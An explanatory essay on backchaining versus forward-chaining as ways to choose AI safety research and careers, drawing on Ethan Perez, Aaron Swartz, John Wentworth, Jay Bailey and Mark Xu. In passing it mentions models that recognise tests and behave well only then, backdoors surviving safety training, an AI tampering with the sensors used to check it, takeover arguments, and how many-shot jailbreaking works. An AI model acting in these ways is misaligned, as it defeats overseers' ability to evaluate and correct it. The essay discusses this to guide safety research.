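# Backchaining and forward-chaining in choosing AI safety research and careers

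## What the two approaches are and where the argument came from

Backchaining and forward-chaining are two ways of deciding what to work on. Someone who backchains starts from the outcome they want and works backward, asking what would bring about each step, until they reach one they can take now. Someone who forward-chains starts from the skills, tools and promising results they already have and builds on whatever works. People who want to reduce the risks of advanced AI disagree about which approach to recommend, both to researchers choosing a project and to newcomers choosing a career.

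In *How I select alignment research projects*, a 2024 interview, Ethan Perez described two projects that he worked on as a researcher at the AI company Anthropic and chose in opposite ways. The first tested whether a language model can tell when someone is testing it, an ability known as situational awareness. It began with a question he woke up wanting to put to a model, and he kept going because the answers looked interesting. He knew that other people cared about situational awareness, but he had never ranked it against other problems. The second project aimed to make models harder to trick into giving dangerous help, which the field calls adversarial robustness. He chose it because he expected that people would soon be able to talk models out of their safeguards with serious consequences, and he thought developers had to solve certain safety problems before they built anything more powerful.

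A forward-chainer would pick the situational-awareness tests, because a few hours of work have already produced something to build on. A backchainer would ask what has to be in place before the next, more dangerous models arrive, and would probably pick robustness. But a backchainer could also pick the situational-awareness tests. If developers rely on tests to decide whether a model is safe to release, a model that behaves well because it recognises the test makes the results unreliable. So a forward-chainer and a backchainer can choose the same project and still disagree about what counts as a good reason for choosing it.

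### Rules run forwards and backwards

The terms come from an older kind of AI. In the 1970s researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on treating bacterial infections. It was an expert system: it held specialists' knowledge as several hundred if-then rules, and a separate part of the program linked the rules together to reach conclusions. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe's 1984 book about the program, describes two ways of doing the linking. Three everyday rules are enough to show both:

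1. If it rained heavily overnight, the river is high.
2. If the river is high, the ferry does not run.
3. If the ferry does not run, the post arrives late.

Forward chaining starts from data. If the user enters that it rained heavily, the program uses rule 1 to infer that the river is high, rule 2 to infer that the ferry is cancelled, and rule 3 to infer that the post will be late. Backward chaining starts from a goal, such as finding out whether the post will be late. The program looks for a rule with that conclusion and finds rule 3, which depends on whether the ferry is cancelled. It then uses rule 2 to trace the ferry back to the river, and rule 1 to trace the river back to the rain. No rule has rain as its conclusion, so the program asks the user whether it rained heavily. If the answer is yes, the program infers that the post will be late.

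The logic is equally sound in both directions, but the program does different work in each. With three rules, the difference is barely noticeable. With several hundred more, about things like wet laundry and cancelled football matches, forward chaining draws every conclusion that follows from rain, and most of them are useless to someone waiting for a letter. Backward chaining skips the rules that have no bearing on the letter, but someone has to name the goal first, and it won't find anything that nobody thought to ask about.

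The best direction for a program depended on its problem. In *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form*, a later chapter of the same book, Buchanan and Shortliffe compare MYCIN with DENDRAL, an earlier Stanford program that worked out the structure of unknown chemical compounds. DENDRAL started with a compound's mass spectrum, which narrowed the possible structures to a manageable number, so it could propose candidates and run its rules forward to test them. MYCIN had no single piece of data that narrowed the possibilities this way, and its designers didn't think it reasonable to make a physician type in all the relevant facts about a patient before the program did anything. Working backward from the diagnosis let MYCIN ask only for what it needed, usually in questions that took a one-word answer.

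Even MYCIN did not use backward chaining alone. Physicians complained that its questions came in an odd order, so the designers had it open each topic with a fixed set of questions. They also made some rules run forward as soon as an answer came in. Once the organism was identified, for example, the program could fill in the organism's shape and staining properties without asking for them.

The analogy with choosing research is limited because MYCIN started with rules that specialists had checked, and nobody has such rules for making advanced AI safe. A person who reasons back from a good outcome has to invent the rules along the way ("if we had reliable tests, companies would hold back dangerous models"), and each one is a guess about how the world works. A forward-chainer avoids some of that guessing but doesn't know where the chain leads.

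### Swartz's theory of change

In March 2010, the programmer and activist Aaron Swartz applied much the same contrast to human plans in *Theory of Change*, without using either term. He contrasted a theory of change with what he called a "theory of action", which starts from what people already know how to do. His main example was a wish to shrink the American defence budget. Most people, he wrote, respond with a skill they already have, so a blogger writes a post about the budget, a professional writer a book, and an academic some papers.

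With a theory of change, one works backwards from the goal, figuring out concretely how to achieve each step. In Swartz's example, the goal is a smaller budget. Congress passes one if majorities in both houses vote for it and the president signs. Politicians vote for things because they think them right, because it helps them get re-elected, or because of peer pressure and other psychological motives. Swartz follows the first motive. Someone has to make the case that a cut is right, but a politician will only smile and nod at a stranger, so the campaigner needs to find the people whom politicians trust and persuade those people instead. After that, a measure still has to be drafted and introduced, and the votes held together.

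The example works because the blog post never appears in the chain. The post might still do some good, and Swartz allowed that a single post may not be worth this much thought. He was criticising organisations in Washington that spent millions of dollars a year without asking these questions. In another post, *A Theory of Change*, he observed that most campaigns have a couple of steps at the beginning (write to your congressman) and a couple at the end (global warming stops), with something like a miracle in the middle.

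Yet Swartz's own chain also stops before it reaches a step he could take now. He breaks off at the people politicians trust, remarking that one could go on like this for a while, and he does the same with his second example, a plan to write a bestseller. Seth Finkelstein commented under the post that a person can reason all the way back and discover that they cannot do the first step, that nobody knows how to, or that trying would be very risky. This is only a caveat for a defence budget, since people have passed budgets before and the process is well known, but it is a much more serious problem for a goal that nobody has ever reached.

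Swartz first heard the term "theory of change" among non-profits. It now usually means any stated chain of steps from a piece of work to the outcome it should help bring about, however its owner arrived at it. Backchaining is one way to produce such a chain, but the two are easily confused. The planning worksheet *Theory of Change (i.e. back Chaining and reverse planning)* equates them in its title, refers readers to Swartz before they start, and tells them to keep asking what each step requires until they can answer yes to "Can I do that step tomorrow?" Swartz himself did not always work this way, as a commenter pointed out on *Why a theory of change is better than a theory of action*, a post that applies his contrast to choosing a path in life. He believed that a healthy public conversation mattered, and this led him to help develop RSS, a format for following websites, without needing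 to foresee every later step. His reasoning was still a theory of change, with most of the steps left out. A forward-chainer can also have a theory of change, and may well write it down only after seeing the results.

### How the words reached AI safety

Computer scientists had long shortened "backward chaining" to "backchaining". *Rule-Based Expert Systems*, a University of Texas course page, describes MYCIN's algorithm as "basically backchaining". Two overlapping communities then began using the short form for personal and strategic planning: the rationalists, who gather around the forum LessWrong and are interested in how to reason well, and the effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. By February 2018, LessWrong members were discussing it as a term they had recently begun to hear from one another. Swartz's post came up almost at once,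 as did objections, including that no chess player plans an opening by reasoning back from one particular checkmate.

The word "backchaining" has since spread widely, but its meaning varies. In *The "Backchaining to Local Search" Technique in AI Alignment*, adamShimi (2020) used it for the narrow technical exercise of taking a feared problem with AI systems and working out how an ordinary training process could produce it. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Lynette Bye, a productivity coach for effective altruists, discussed back-chaining as a way of reaching personal goals. The Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *Theory of change* lists the word as a name for working back from a goal to the first step. In February 2023, Stein-Perlman's *Framing AI strategy* called backchaining from goals to the actions of companies and governments the standard approach to AI strategy. He wanted to supplement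 it with something closer to forward-chaining, by listing what those companies and governments can do and looking for good moves they had overlooked.

Laboratory researchers often use other words for the same thing. Perez talks about "top-down" and "bottom-up" projects.

### Why the choice is hard in AI safety

Most careers do not force people to choose between backchaining and forward-chaining. When the feedback loop is short, it makes little difference whether someone starts from the end goal or from what they can do now, because they can find mistakes before they do much harm. For example, a baker who wants to sell more bread can try a new recipe in the morning, count the unsold loaves that evening, and adjust the recipe the next day.

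In AI safety, the loop between daily work and the final goal is long, and parts of it are missing. Much of the technical work concerns alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the aims their developers or users intend, in the hope that people will get safely through the arrival of systems far more capable than themselves. *Have an unreasonably specific story about the future*, a LessWrong post in favour of backchaining, opens with an example of the gap between goal and daily work. Its writer wants to lower the chance that AI kills everyone, and is spending the day on a security form for the Australian government, some evaluation submissions and the post itself.

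Success is also hard to recognise, because a model that behaves well in a test may still behave badly in use. Perez gave this as the reason for caring whether models know they are being tested. His team had also worked with models that had hidden goals or backdoors, meaning bad behaviour that appears only when something triggers it, and found that the standard safety training of the time did not always remove them.

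Perez recalled that around the time of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, so few alignment researchers studied language models that a day of opportunistic experiments could achieve more than a day of reasoning from first principles. He thought each new generation of models creates similar opportunities. Fast progress can favour forward-chaining, since a careful plan may be out of date before anyone finishes it. Perez thought it also gave researchers a reason to backchain, because as models came closer to doing real harm, some problems had to be solved before others, and the order in which researchers solved them mattered more than how easy they were.

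For the researcher with two projects, the situational-awareness tests are tractable, meaning that effort now should bring visible progress. Tractability matters less if the bottleneck, the missing element that holds back everything else, is elsewhere. Stein-Perlman thought that one bottleneck was knowing what would be good for people to do, in which case some of the most useful work is planning. The researcher can also consider counterfactual impact, the difference a piece of work makes compared with what would have happened without it. If another group is about to run the same tests, running them first adds little, however well they go. Perez would spend half an hour finding out what such a group was doing and, if it was working on the same problem, either join it or move on. Someone choosing a career can also consider comparative advantage, meaning the work that requires them to give up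 least, relative to others.

Backchaining typically fails because the chain never reaches a step anyone can take, so nothing gets done, or because it produces an elaborate plan whose middle steps are speculation. Forward-chaining fails when each project follows sensibly from the one before and produces papers, but the work drifts until, after some years, it has little to do with the problem that prompted it.

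Hardly anyone recommends either approach in its pure form. Perez told his interviewers he could not say which he used more. He had chosen robustness from the top down, but he used early experiments to choose between training the model to resist attacks, monitoring it in use, and looking for warning signs in its internal workings. Mikita Balesni, a researcher at the evaluation group Apollo and one of the interviewers, suggested that this was really a top-down approach, since Perez had picked the topic based on the goal and used the experiments only to pick his tools. Perez answered with the example of the situational-awareness tests, where he had started from an easy experiment and never asked whether the topic was the most important one available. People disagree about which approach should take priority when the two conflict, and about whether a researcher with a promising result but no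 clear account of why it matters should continue.

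## The case for working back from what success requires

A researcher who spends three years on the wrong problem in AI safety may never find out, because colleagues will praise good papers whether or not the work makes anyone safer. People who recommend backchaining argue that the researcher therefore has to look for the mistake beforehand, by writing down how the work would help and checking each step. This takes only one believable route from the work to the outcome, not a prediction of the future, but they suspect that many projects don't have one.

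### Writing the story down

*Have an unreasonably specific story about the future* turns the check into a short exercise. Its writer, Jay Bailey, is a former software engineer who spent eighteen months at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. He first names the outcome he wants, which is to lower the odds that humanity wipes itself out with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Then he lists the critical paths, or broad ways of getting there. He sees two, making it more likely that people build superintelligence safely and making it less likely that they build it unsafely. Ambitious alignment research belongs on the first path, while governance and AI control belong on the second. AI control uses safeguards such as monitoring to get useful work out of models that may be untrustworthy. Bailey rejects any plan that is unlikely to help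 on either path, so he doesn't have to examine every plan in detail.

For the plans that survive, he writes out the steps between the work and the path, then goes back and asks whether each one is realistic. One of his examples is a job testing a company's models for biological risk, such as the risk that a model helps someone make a dangerous pathogen. He calls the company OpenBrain. Slightly shortened, the story runs like this:

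1. Evaluations show how dangerous a model is but don't make it safer, so the job belongs on the second path.
2. For the results to matter, someone has to make a decision because of them, such as regulating a dangerous model or holding it back.
3. OpenBrain is more likely to listen to its own testers than to outsiders, so the job should be at OpenBrain.
4. Biological risk worries OpenBrain enough that a bad result could lead it to withhold a model or slow down.
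5. This particular evaluation tells OpenBrain something important about that risk.

Bailey thinks the story depends most on the fourth step. Someone has much more reason to take the job if they believe OpenBrain has a reasonable chance of changing course after a bad result. This is true however good the evaluation is, because a brilliant test that managers ignore protects people no better than a poor one. A tester who simply got on with the work would learn every day whether the test was improving, but might go for years without learning whether anyone would act on it. Writing the story down lets the tester look into the fourth step before accepting the job, for instance by asking whether OpenBrain has ever delayed a release over a test result. After that, the tester only needs to check the fifth step for each new evaluation and occasionally return to the earlier ones.

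The story is "unreasonably specific" because each added detail makes it less likely to come true exactly as written. If it has five independent steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of holding, the whole story has about a 33 per cent chance. Bailey accepts this, since he isn't making a forecast, and the work might also help in ways the story leaves out. Multiplying the chances also shows where to direct effort, because raising a step from 20 to 40 per cent doubles the chance of the whole story, while raising one from 90 to 100 per cent increases it by only a ninth.

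In *Emile Delcourt's Shortform*, a reader who tried the exercise reasoned that decision-makers would favour caution if someone showed them a compelling case that AI could do irreversible damage, and that good tests and demonstrations could make that case. When a convinced official asked what to do next, Delcourt's answer would be to "organize behavior change" through chokepoints. A reply objected that a politician would lose interest at this last step, because it named no behaviour and no system to change. The earlier steps were still useful for choosing experiments, since Delcourt could ask before running one whether any plausible result would strengthen the case.

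The test works on policies as well as jobs. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, reported in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) that many proposals for handling advanced AI fail when someone tries to write a plausible scenario in which they make the world better. The group also thought that finding the weak points this way could improve a proposal. It has since worked back from success on a much larger scale in a 2026 scenario. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes that scenario as a road map, which sets out the best course of action the group could devise and what would happen if people followed it.

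A plan can pass the test without being the best one available, as Bailey shows with a story of his own. In the story, avoiding superintelligence requires international coordination, which depends on willing politicians. Politicians pay some attention to the public, and people warm to arguments they hear often. Friends and family are members of the public, so one should talk to them about extinction risk. Bailey considers every step sound, but the story doesn't show that talking to friends and family does more good than writing to a representative or finding a larger audience. For that comparison he uses a separate model, a "bullseye" with the most powerful decision-makers at its centre.

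He also warns against reaching for a plausible story, since sometimes the work doesn't help. The exercise's main weakness in practice is probably that a researcher who already loves a project can usually invent five steps that lead from it to a good outcome. That researcher is also the least likely to notice which step is wishful.

### How easy problems can take over a field

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, says in his post *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) that the large majority of AI safety researchers are "streetlighting", or working on a problem because it is easy instead of working on the one that matters. The post opens with the old joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight, because that is where the light is. Wentworth says that easy problems have crowded out the ones that might be bottlenecks to human survival.

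Wentworth doesn't try to prove this. He says that answering every researcher's defence of their own work would take hundreds of pages, so he refers doubters to other posts. In one of them, Nate Soares argues that current proposals neglect a "hard bit" of the problem, which is that an AI system's abilities may suddenly start to carry over to new situations much better than its alignment does. Critics complained that Wentworth was assuming the point in dispute. In a later review, Thomas Kwa said that the linked posts did not explain well enough why Wentworth held his view. That is a fair complaint about his verdict on the field. But the post's account of how such a thing could happen doesn't depend on that verdict, and is worth following even for someone who rejects it.

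Wentworth imagines two newcomers. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI model to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a human judge can spot the flaws. After a few months Alice understands why ELK is hard, correctly concludes that she is making no progress, and moves to governance. Bob has small but tangible results, so he continues and his funders keep paying him. His progress is easy to see, even though its effect on human survival is hard to measure.

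Some made-up numbers show how quickly this adds up. Suppose fifty newcomers start on a hard problem and fifty on an easy one. After a year, 20 per cent of the first group and 80 per cent of the second have results, and only those people stay, which leaves ten and forty. After another year at the same rates, two and thirty-two remain, so 94 per cent of the field works on the easy problem. The people who remain then supervise the next newcomers and advise the funders. Nobody had to reason badly for this to happen. Alice was right that she had no traction, Bob did honest work, and the funders used the only evidence they had.

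The calculation doesn't take into account how important either problem is, so the result would be the same if the easy problem were the one that mattered, which Wentworth says is possible. The selection model therefore can't show that a popular line of research is worthless. But it gives newcomers a reason not to treat popularity as evidence that the research is worthwhile, because the research would have become popular either way.

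Wentworth adds a version for AI companies. In it, a chief executive who wants to win the race to build advanced AI also needs a safety strategy, and consults two serious thinkers. One believes that alignment is very difficult and that racing is incompatible with it. The other's view, read generously, allows that racing is sometimes good. The executive adopts the second view, and the version that spreads through the company is even more favorable to racing. Kwa disliked most of the post but agreed that companies have real incentives to think alignment is easy.

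### When the lit ground is the right place to look

Kwa mainly disagreed with Wentworth's use of the term "streetlighting". He thought much of what Wentworth described was correct prioritisation by tractability. If one problem is ten times as important as another but a researcher is fifty times less likely to make progress on it, the less important problem is the better choice, and nobody should feel ashamed of choosing it.

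This holds as long as the benefits of solving the two problems add up. If they multiply, as the steps in Bailey's stories do, it can be badly wrong. If the important problem is a bottleneck, meaning that every solution depends on solving it, then progress on the easier problem does almost no good until someone solves the important one, however tractable the easier one is. Much of the disagreement about streetlighting is over whether alignment is more like a set of improvements that each help on their own or a series of steps that must all succeed.

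Other critics attacked the example. A commenter under *The Field of AI Alignment* thought Wentworth was far too confident that ELK had proved too hard for Alice and that Bob's work on debate led nowhere. The commenter argued that a mathematical proof that an approach cannot work would justify giving up on it, but that there were only worst-case objections to ELK and debate, and a patchwork of imperfect methods might still succeed. The commenter also thought people often decide that trial and error can't work because they stopped at the first apparent hurdle, which would make Alice the one who was mistaken.

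Leo Gao conceded more. He agreed that most alignment work on existing kinds of models was basically streetlighting, but denied that this discredited the field. He wrote that most work in any field is poor, and that a few people do good work anyway. He estimated that at least 90 per cent of the papers at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, contribute nothing towards general AI, yet AI has advanced alarmingly fast. He also recalled the language researchers who dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern-matching that made no progress on real understanding. Those researchers wanted to attack the hard problem directly, but the progress came from neural networks.

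Wentworth replied that the amount of weak work bothered him less than the fact that, in alignment, weak ideas spread best. Gao answered that this had been true of AI in general. Many academics disliked GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and hardly anyone noticed the first major paper on how language models improve with scale when it appeared. Gao seems to have the better argument, but the people who scaled up language models could measure how well each model predicted text, so they knew they were making progress even without others' approval. Alignment researchers have no comparable measure of what they care about.

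Instead of using such a number, Wentworth asked whether the work would still be relevant once someone had solved the rest of the problem and several things had changed in ways nobody could predict. He thought most work on current models would not be. He made an exception for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model, which he said might plausibly get to the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seemed to have.

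### The flinch

Selection acts on people who have already chosen a problem, but Wentworth had noticed that newcomers drift towards easy problems before any funder has judged them. He explains this with a third character, Carol, who is also studying ELK. She realises that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, which would hide the worst problems and leave nobody able to learn from them. She briefly wonders whether a solution could work without accurate sensors. Wentworth says this is the first time she has thought about the real problem. But she sees nowhere to start, and within seconds she turns back to something easier.

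She comes up with her reasons afterwards. She may introduce an assumption that removes the difficulty, as players of the puzzle game Baba Is You reliably did in a workshop Wentworth mentions. She may say that a partial solution is useful at the margin, or that her work is for near-term AIs, which will solve the harder problems themselves. Most often she doesn't think about it at all, because the people around her treat her work as useful. Wentworth sees little point in arguing with these reasons, since someone who is flinching from the difficulty will always find another.

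This makes the diagnosis very hard to refute. A researcher who spent a month on the hard version and then decided that the simpler one was a better use of time would give the same reasons as Carol, and Wentworth gives no way to tell the two apart. One reviewer dismissed the idea as "armchair psychologizing". Wentworth's better argument doesn't depend on psychology. Researchers often tell him that their work may be one part of a larger solution. He thinks that fitting into a solution whose details they don't know is a difficult requirement, and that they have done nothing to meet it. He admits that he usually ends the conversation before he gets to this point. A researcher can check whether their work fits by writing out the missing steps. "Near-term AIs will solve the rest" counts as a step, and people can argue about how likely it is.

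A commenter under *The Field of AI Alignment* offered another explanation for why so few people work on the hard theoretical problems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) pioneered the mathematical study of goal-directed systems as a route to alignment, and when it more or less declared defeat, many people concluded that the whole approach was hopeless. Some of the researchers whom Wentworth suspects of flinching from the hard problems may simply have believed the experts.

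### Wentworth's remedy

Alice gave up on the hard problem because she was making no progress, and Carol turned away from it because she saw no way to make any. Wentworth therefore wants to recruit people who can make progress on it. In his experience these are most often physicists, who tend to see ways to approach problems that stump others, and he cites the attendees of ILIAD, an alignment theory conference, as an example. He blames the shortage of such people on recruitment through effective altruist student clubs, which bring in fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates. He says the work requires roughly the skill of a "physics postdoc", though he notes that he has only an undergraduate degree himself. He would also like the newcomers to form a community mostly separate from the existing field, so that a different kind of work earns attention.

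He later explained that he meant physicists' knowledge of applied mathematics more than their raw intelligence. People usually find a way into a hard problem by noticing that it resembles something they know and borrowing the tools that worked there. He thought self-study could in principle supply most of that knowledge if the learner stayed motivated.

Kwa replied that Wentworth was verifiably wrong about the technical background of the people on MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, but he gave no figures. If Kwa is right, a lack of skill does not explain what the field works on, and recruiting more skilled people may not change it. A physics doctoral student commented on *The Field of AI Alignment* to ask how to get involved. The student was willing to work for little pay on someone else's grand theory, but the only lead was to apply to MATS, which the student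 thought sounded like a good way to end up streetlighting.

The remedy also makes it hard to decide whom to fund. One commenter argued that the hard problems require, above all, a willingness to stay confused for years, as Einstein did. Another replied that if good work looks like nothing for years, funders can't tell whom to support. A separate community would have the same difficulty, because someone in it would still have to decide which of the confused people to fund. A third commenter thought that theorists can't reliably tell whether they are heading towards something useful, and could end up with elegant mathematics that has no application. They would then have drifted despite starting from the hard problem.

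*The Plan*, an earlier post by Wentworth, shows what he hopes such people would do. His first step is to clear up basic confusions about agency, meaning what it is for a system to have goals and act on them. The second is to build an AI that learns human values and acts on them. The third is an ellipsis, and the fourth is "profit!" The ending is a joke, but it leaves the same gap in the middle that Swartz complained of in political campaigns. Wentworth copes with the gap by looking for a problem that blocks many routes at once, so he doesn't have to know in advance which route will work.

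He settled on abstraction, and in particular on finding a reliable way to measure the high-level concepts a system uses. Without one, he argues, nobody can say whether a trained network contains something like an agent, whether its concept of a tree matches the human one, or how to express what people care about in terms a machine can use. He sees so many known problems that depend on abstraction that he expects others he hasn't thought of do too.

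He doubts that trial and error can replace this kind of understanding, because people can only improve a design step by step if they can recognise an improvement. He writes that no reasonable amount of work on extending the range of gliders will get anyone to the moon. He still wants experiments, but to test the theory, as an engineer planning a skyscraper tests beams and columns before trying to build ever taller towers. At the time, he expected advanced AI in perhaps 10 to 15 years. He would switch to assembling the best available solution only when 18 to 24 months were left, since he thought even partial progress on understanding would be worth more than anything else he could do until then.

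Reasoning back from the right goal does not guarantee a good plan. MIRI had been thinking about the final outcome all along. A commenter on *What Just Happened*, Richard Ngo's retrospective on the alignment field, recalled that MIRI spent years planning for a small team, with perhaps a single philosopher, to build a friendly AI that would improve itself, and took this as evidence that people are very bad at strategy.

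### Starting from failure

In 2020 Mark Xu proposed a variant that doesn't require a complete story of success. He asks readers to imagine a bomb about to go off. Someone who backchains from "nobody gets hurt" might decide to defuse the bomb, realise that this takes training, and look for a class on bomb disposal, which would take too long. Xu instead asks why the explosion would hurt people. It would throw out fragments, there are people nearby, and nothing stands between them and the bomb. Each of these facts suggests an action, such as moving the people or putting up a barrier.

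The logic is the reverse of Bailey's. A success story works only if every step holds, whereas a complete failure story no longer holds if any one step is broken. Xu also thought it was easier to be specific about an expected disaster than about a success that is hard to picture. He applied the method to an argument by Ngo with four main steps: people will build very capable AI, it will pursue large-scale goals of its own, those goals will conflict with human ones, and it will end up in control. He set the first step aside because the economic incentives to build such systems looked too strong to resist. The second and third seemed the most uncertain, so he broke them down into six research questions, including how to stop an AI's goals from growing large in scope and whether some simple goal, such as winning a debate, might be safe to give it.

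Bailey's biological-risk tester could use either method. In a failure story, a company releases a dangerous model because it doesn't know what the model can do, and the evaluation is meant to prevent this by providing that knowledge. The weakness is the same as before, since a company could know about the danger and release the model anyway, with the same disastrous result.

The main difficulty with Xu's method is that disaster can come by other routes. If there is only one route and researchers have a 90 per cent chance of blocking it, the remaining risk is 10 per cent. If there are ten independent routes, each with the same chance of being blocked, the chance of blocking them all is about 35 per cent, and that counts only the routes someone has thought of. Xu compared this with checking the first ten lines of a thousand-line program, where finding no bug should make the programmer only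 a little more confident that the program works. He concluded that breaking failure stories makes most sense for people who expect AI to turn out safe unless something specific goes wrong. People who expect disaster by default do better to work back from success, because a design with good general reasons to be safe also covers dangers that nobody has listed. When several failure stories share a step, breaking that step is worth more than breaking any other, for the same reason that Wentworth looks for a problem that blocks many routes.

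Commenters disagreed about how someone who is unsure should divide their time. Suppose a researcher thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that building a success story is the more useful approach and a 20 per cent chance that breaking failure stories is. If every hour is equally valuable, the researcher should spend all their time on the more likely one. But returns usually diminish. If the value of the work grows with the logarithm of the time spent, the researcher should choose the share *x* for building a success story that maximises 0.8 log *x* + 0.2 log (1 − *x*). The maximum is where 0.8/*x* = 0.2/(1 − *x*), which gives *x* = 0.8, so the best split matches the probabilities.

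Xu's method also depends on having the right failure story. His example is someone who fears that a ghost in the machine will rewrite an AI's code to remove its constraints. That person might successfully build safeguards that stop AIs from editing their own code and still not reduce the real danger.

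## The case for working forward from tractable projects

Someone who checks every idea against a story of success or failure can spend a long time on the stories before running any experiments. In his 2024 interview, Perez said he had seen many junior researchers spend a month just reading about alignment. The community encourages this and there is plenty to read, but much of it criticises one research direction or another, so newcomers get discouraged, decide that an idea may not be worth pursuing, and set aside one to three months to figure out what to do. Perez recommended that if an idea seems plausible and the first test takes an hour, they run the test and talk to people in the meantime about how to make the work more relevant.

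He himself used to start projects with a month of reading. Later he decided that most of what he read had little to do with his work, and he mostly stopped. By the time of the interview, he thought the right amount of reading depended on the topic. A day is usually enough to find out whether anyone has done relevant work. If they have, as in adversarial robustness, it is worth reading closely because the researcher can learn from results they didn't have to produce. Otherwise, a researcher will learn more from their own experiments.

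The argument depends on mistakes wasting little time. Bailey's tester could lose years to an evaluation that nobody acts on, so it makes sense to check the story first. Perez's trials often take a few hours, and sometimes only a few messages to a model, so he loses little if the direction turns out not to matter. A quick trial can show that a critic is wrong about what today's models do, but not about what much more capable ones would do.

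### From a quick trial to a decision

Perez's bottom-up projects start from a technique that seems to work or a result that looks interesting. He has a rough idea of how the work relates to safety and fills in the details during the project or afterwards.

The first step is a trial that takes a day or less. Perez thinks many areas of alignment research lack experiments more than discussion, because people have long talked about a topic without turning it into something they can test. A trial also improves the discussion. A colleague can judge whether tests of situational awareness are worth building more easily after seeing some actual questions and a model's answers than in the abstract, since so much depends on the details.

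He then writes up the day's experiments, explains why he thinks they matter, and sends the document to people inside and outside Anthropic. Their comments help him decide whether to continue. He also writes two-page proposals that set out a problem, a possible solution, and the experiments he would run. The most useful comment is often that the project wouldn't be very important even if it succeeded completely. He said that people at Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, were especially good at pointing this out.

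A backchainer would ask whether the work matters before starting. Perez also checks this, but he relies heavily on other people's judgement, which may not be reliable. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked ten safety researchers to score 135 research proposals written by an AI model. When two researchers compared the same pair of proposals, they preferred the same one only 53 per cent of the time, about what chance would produce. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. After that, they agreed with researchers outside their pair on 68 per cent of the judgements they held with strong confidence, but on only 49 per cent of all judgements.

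The choices may have been unusually hard, because the model had already filtered out its weaker proposals. When a confident researcher's scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale, others agreed 83 per cent of the time, although this was based on fewer than twenty comparisons. Baig and colleagues attributed 23 per cent of disagreements to different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations, and another 21 per cent to different views of how much importance, tractability and novelty matter. A quick trial can settle some disagreements about facts, though not about what to value, so it makes sense to show colleagues results before asking for their opinion.

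Even if the comments are encouraging, the researcher has to know when to stop. Perez warned about projects that keep making some progress but never produce a clear result. Another week on such a project is easy to justify because it would do some good. He therefore keeps other promising projects in mind and asks whether the current one is better. He also finds it emotionally easier to leave a project for one that excites him more than to leave it because it is failing.

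### How fast the experiments have to be

Perez considers it a warning sign if each experiment takes more than a day, because the researcher can no longer start it in the evening and read the results the next morning. He is also wary of projects that need a month of preparation before the first result. He makes exceptions for very good ideas. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers, may have taken OpenAI's alignment team many months of work before it proved useful. But by default, when a project takes a lot of work to start, he looks for a simpler experiment that would teach him nearly as much.

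*Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, which Perez published six weeks before the interview, sets a limit of about 16 hours for experiments that a researcher runs often. To stay under it, the guide suggests using a smaller model, or testing on 300 to 1,000 examples instead of a full dataset. Perez would first send 10 to 100 messages to various models in an ordinary chat window, then add worked examples to the prompt, then generate several answers and keep the best. He would train a model on examples only after trying those methods, and would generally use reinforcement learning as a last resort because it takes the most time and the most complicated code.

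Speed matters because it is hard to predict which ideas will work. The guide says the first idea to succeed may be the fifth or the twentieth on a researcher's list. A researcher who tests one idea each working day gets through twenty in four weeks, while one who spends a week on each needs almost five months. The slower researcher would have to be much better at choosing ideas to keep up.

The guide also gives rough weights for what makes a strong collaborator: 70 per cent for getting ideas to work quickly, 20 per cent for driving the project's direction, and 10 per cent for deciding which broad directions are important. Perez wrote the list for people joining his projects, and he often sets the direction himself when working with junior collaborators, so the 10 per cent isn't necessarily how much he thinks direction matters in research overall.

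Perez was still working this way in January 2025. In *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows*, he and Hughes distinguish a "de-risk" mode, which aims to answer the most important questions with as little effort as possible, from an "extended project" mode with carefully engineered code. Perez did about 75 per cent of his work in de-risk mode. For example, he first tested many-shot jailbreaking in about 50 lines of code. This technique gets past a model's safeguards by filling a long prompt with examples of an assistant giving harmful answers.

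### A weekend that changed a project

Perez had been building evaluations to test whether models would say they wanted power, or show other undesirable traits. He wrote some of the questions by hand and sent them to Surge, a company whose workers wrote more examples. Each round took about a week, and the workers found the task harder than expected. Perez was spending about 20 per cent of his time on this and the rest on another project.

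He became convinced that language models should be able to write the evaluations. One Friday he told his collaborators that he would get models to do it over the weekend, and the next day he began trying to reproduce one of the existing tests. By the end of the weekend he had a working set of evaluations and a method that could produce hundreds. He dropped his main project because the new results were so much more promising.

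Perez had a reason for wanting the evaluations, but he hadn't planned the method. He found a better way to make them because the slow process frustrated him and a trial took only a weekend. Balesni suggested that people need to struggle with a problem before they can see what a new capability is good for. Perez thought he could have found the method sooner. He now tells people to try a language model whenever he sees them doing a task by hand.

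In an earlier project, Perez changed his goal as well as his method. As an intern at the AI company DeepMind, he wanted hard questions that people didn't know the answers to, so that he could study scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that people can't easily check. He searched collections of Google queries, but most were plain factual questions. A colleague asked whether he had tried generating questions with a language model, and sent him some excellent ones right after their meeting. The team changed direction within a week, and the project eventually became a paper on using language models to find other models' weaknesses.

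That paper was useful for a different problem from the one Perez had started with. A supporter of forward-chaining would say he noticed a better opportunity and took it. A critic would say this is how drift begins, since Perez never asks in the story whether finding weaknesses mattered more than scalable oversight. The stories also come from a researcher explaining what worked for him, so they can't show how often quick trials produce nothing useful.

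### Where the method works less well

Perez's method is most useful just after a new generation of models appears, or after models gain a new ability such as handling images or running code. In areas where people have already done the easy work, such as defending image classifiers against attacks, he tells collaborators to read more first.

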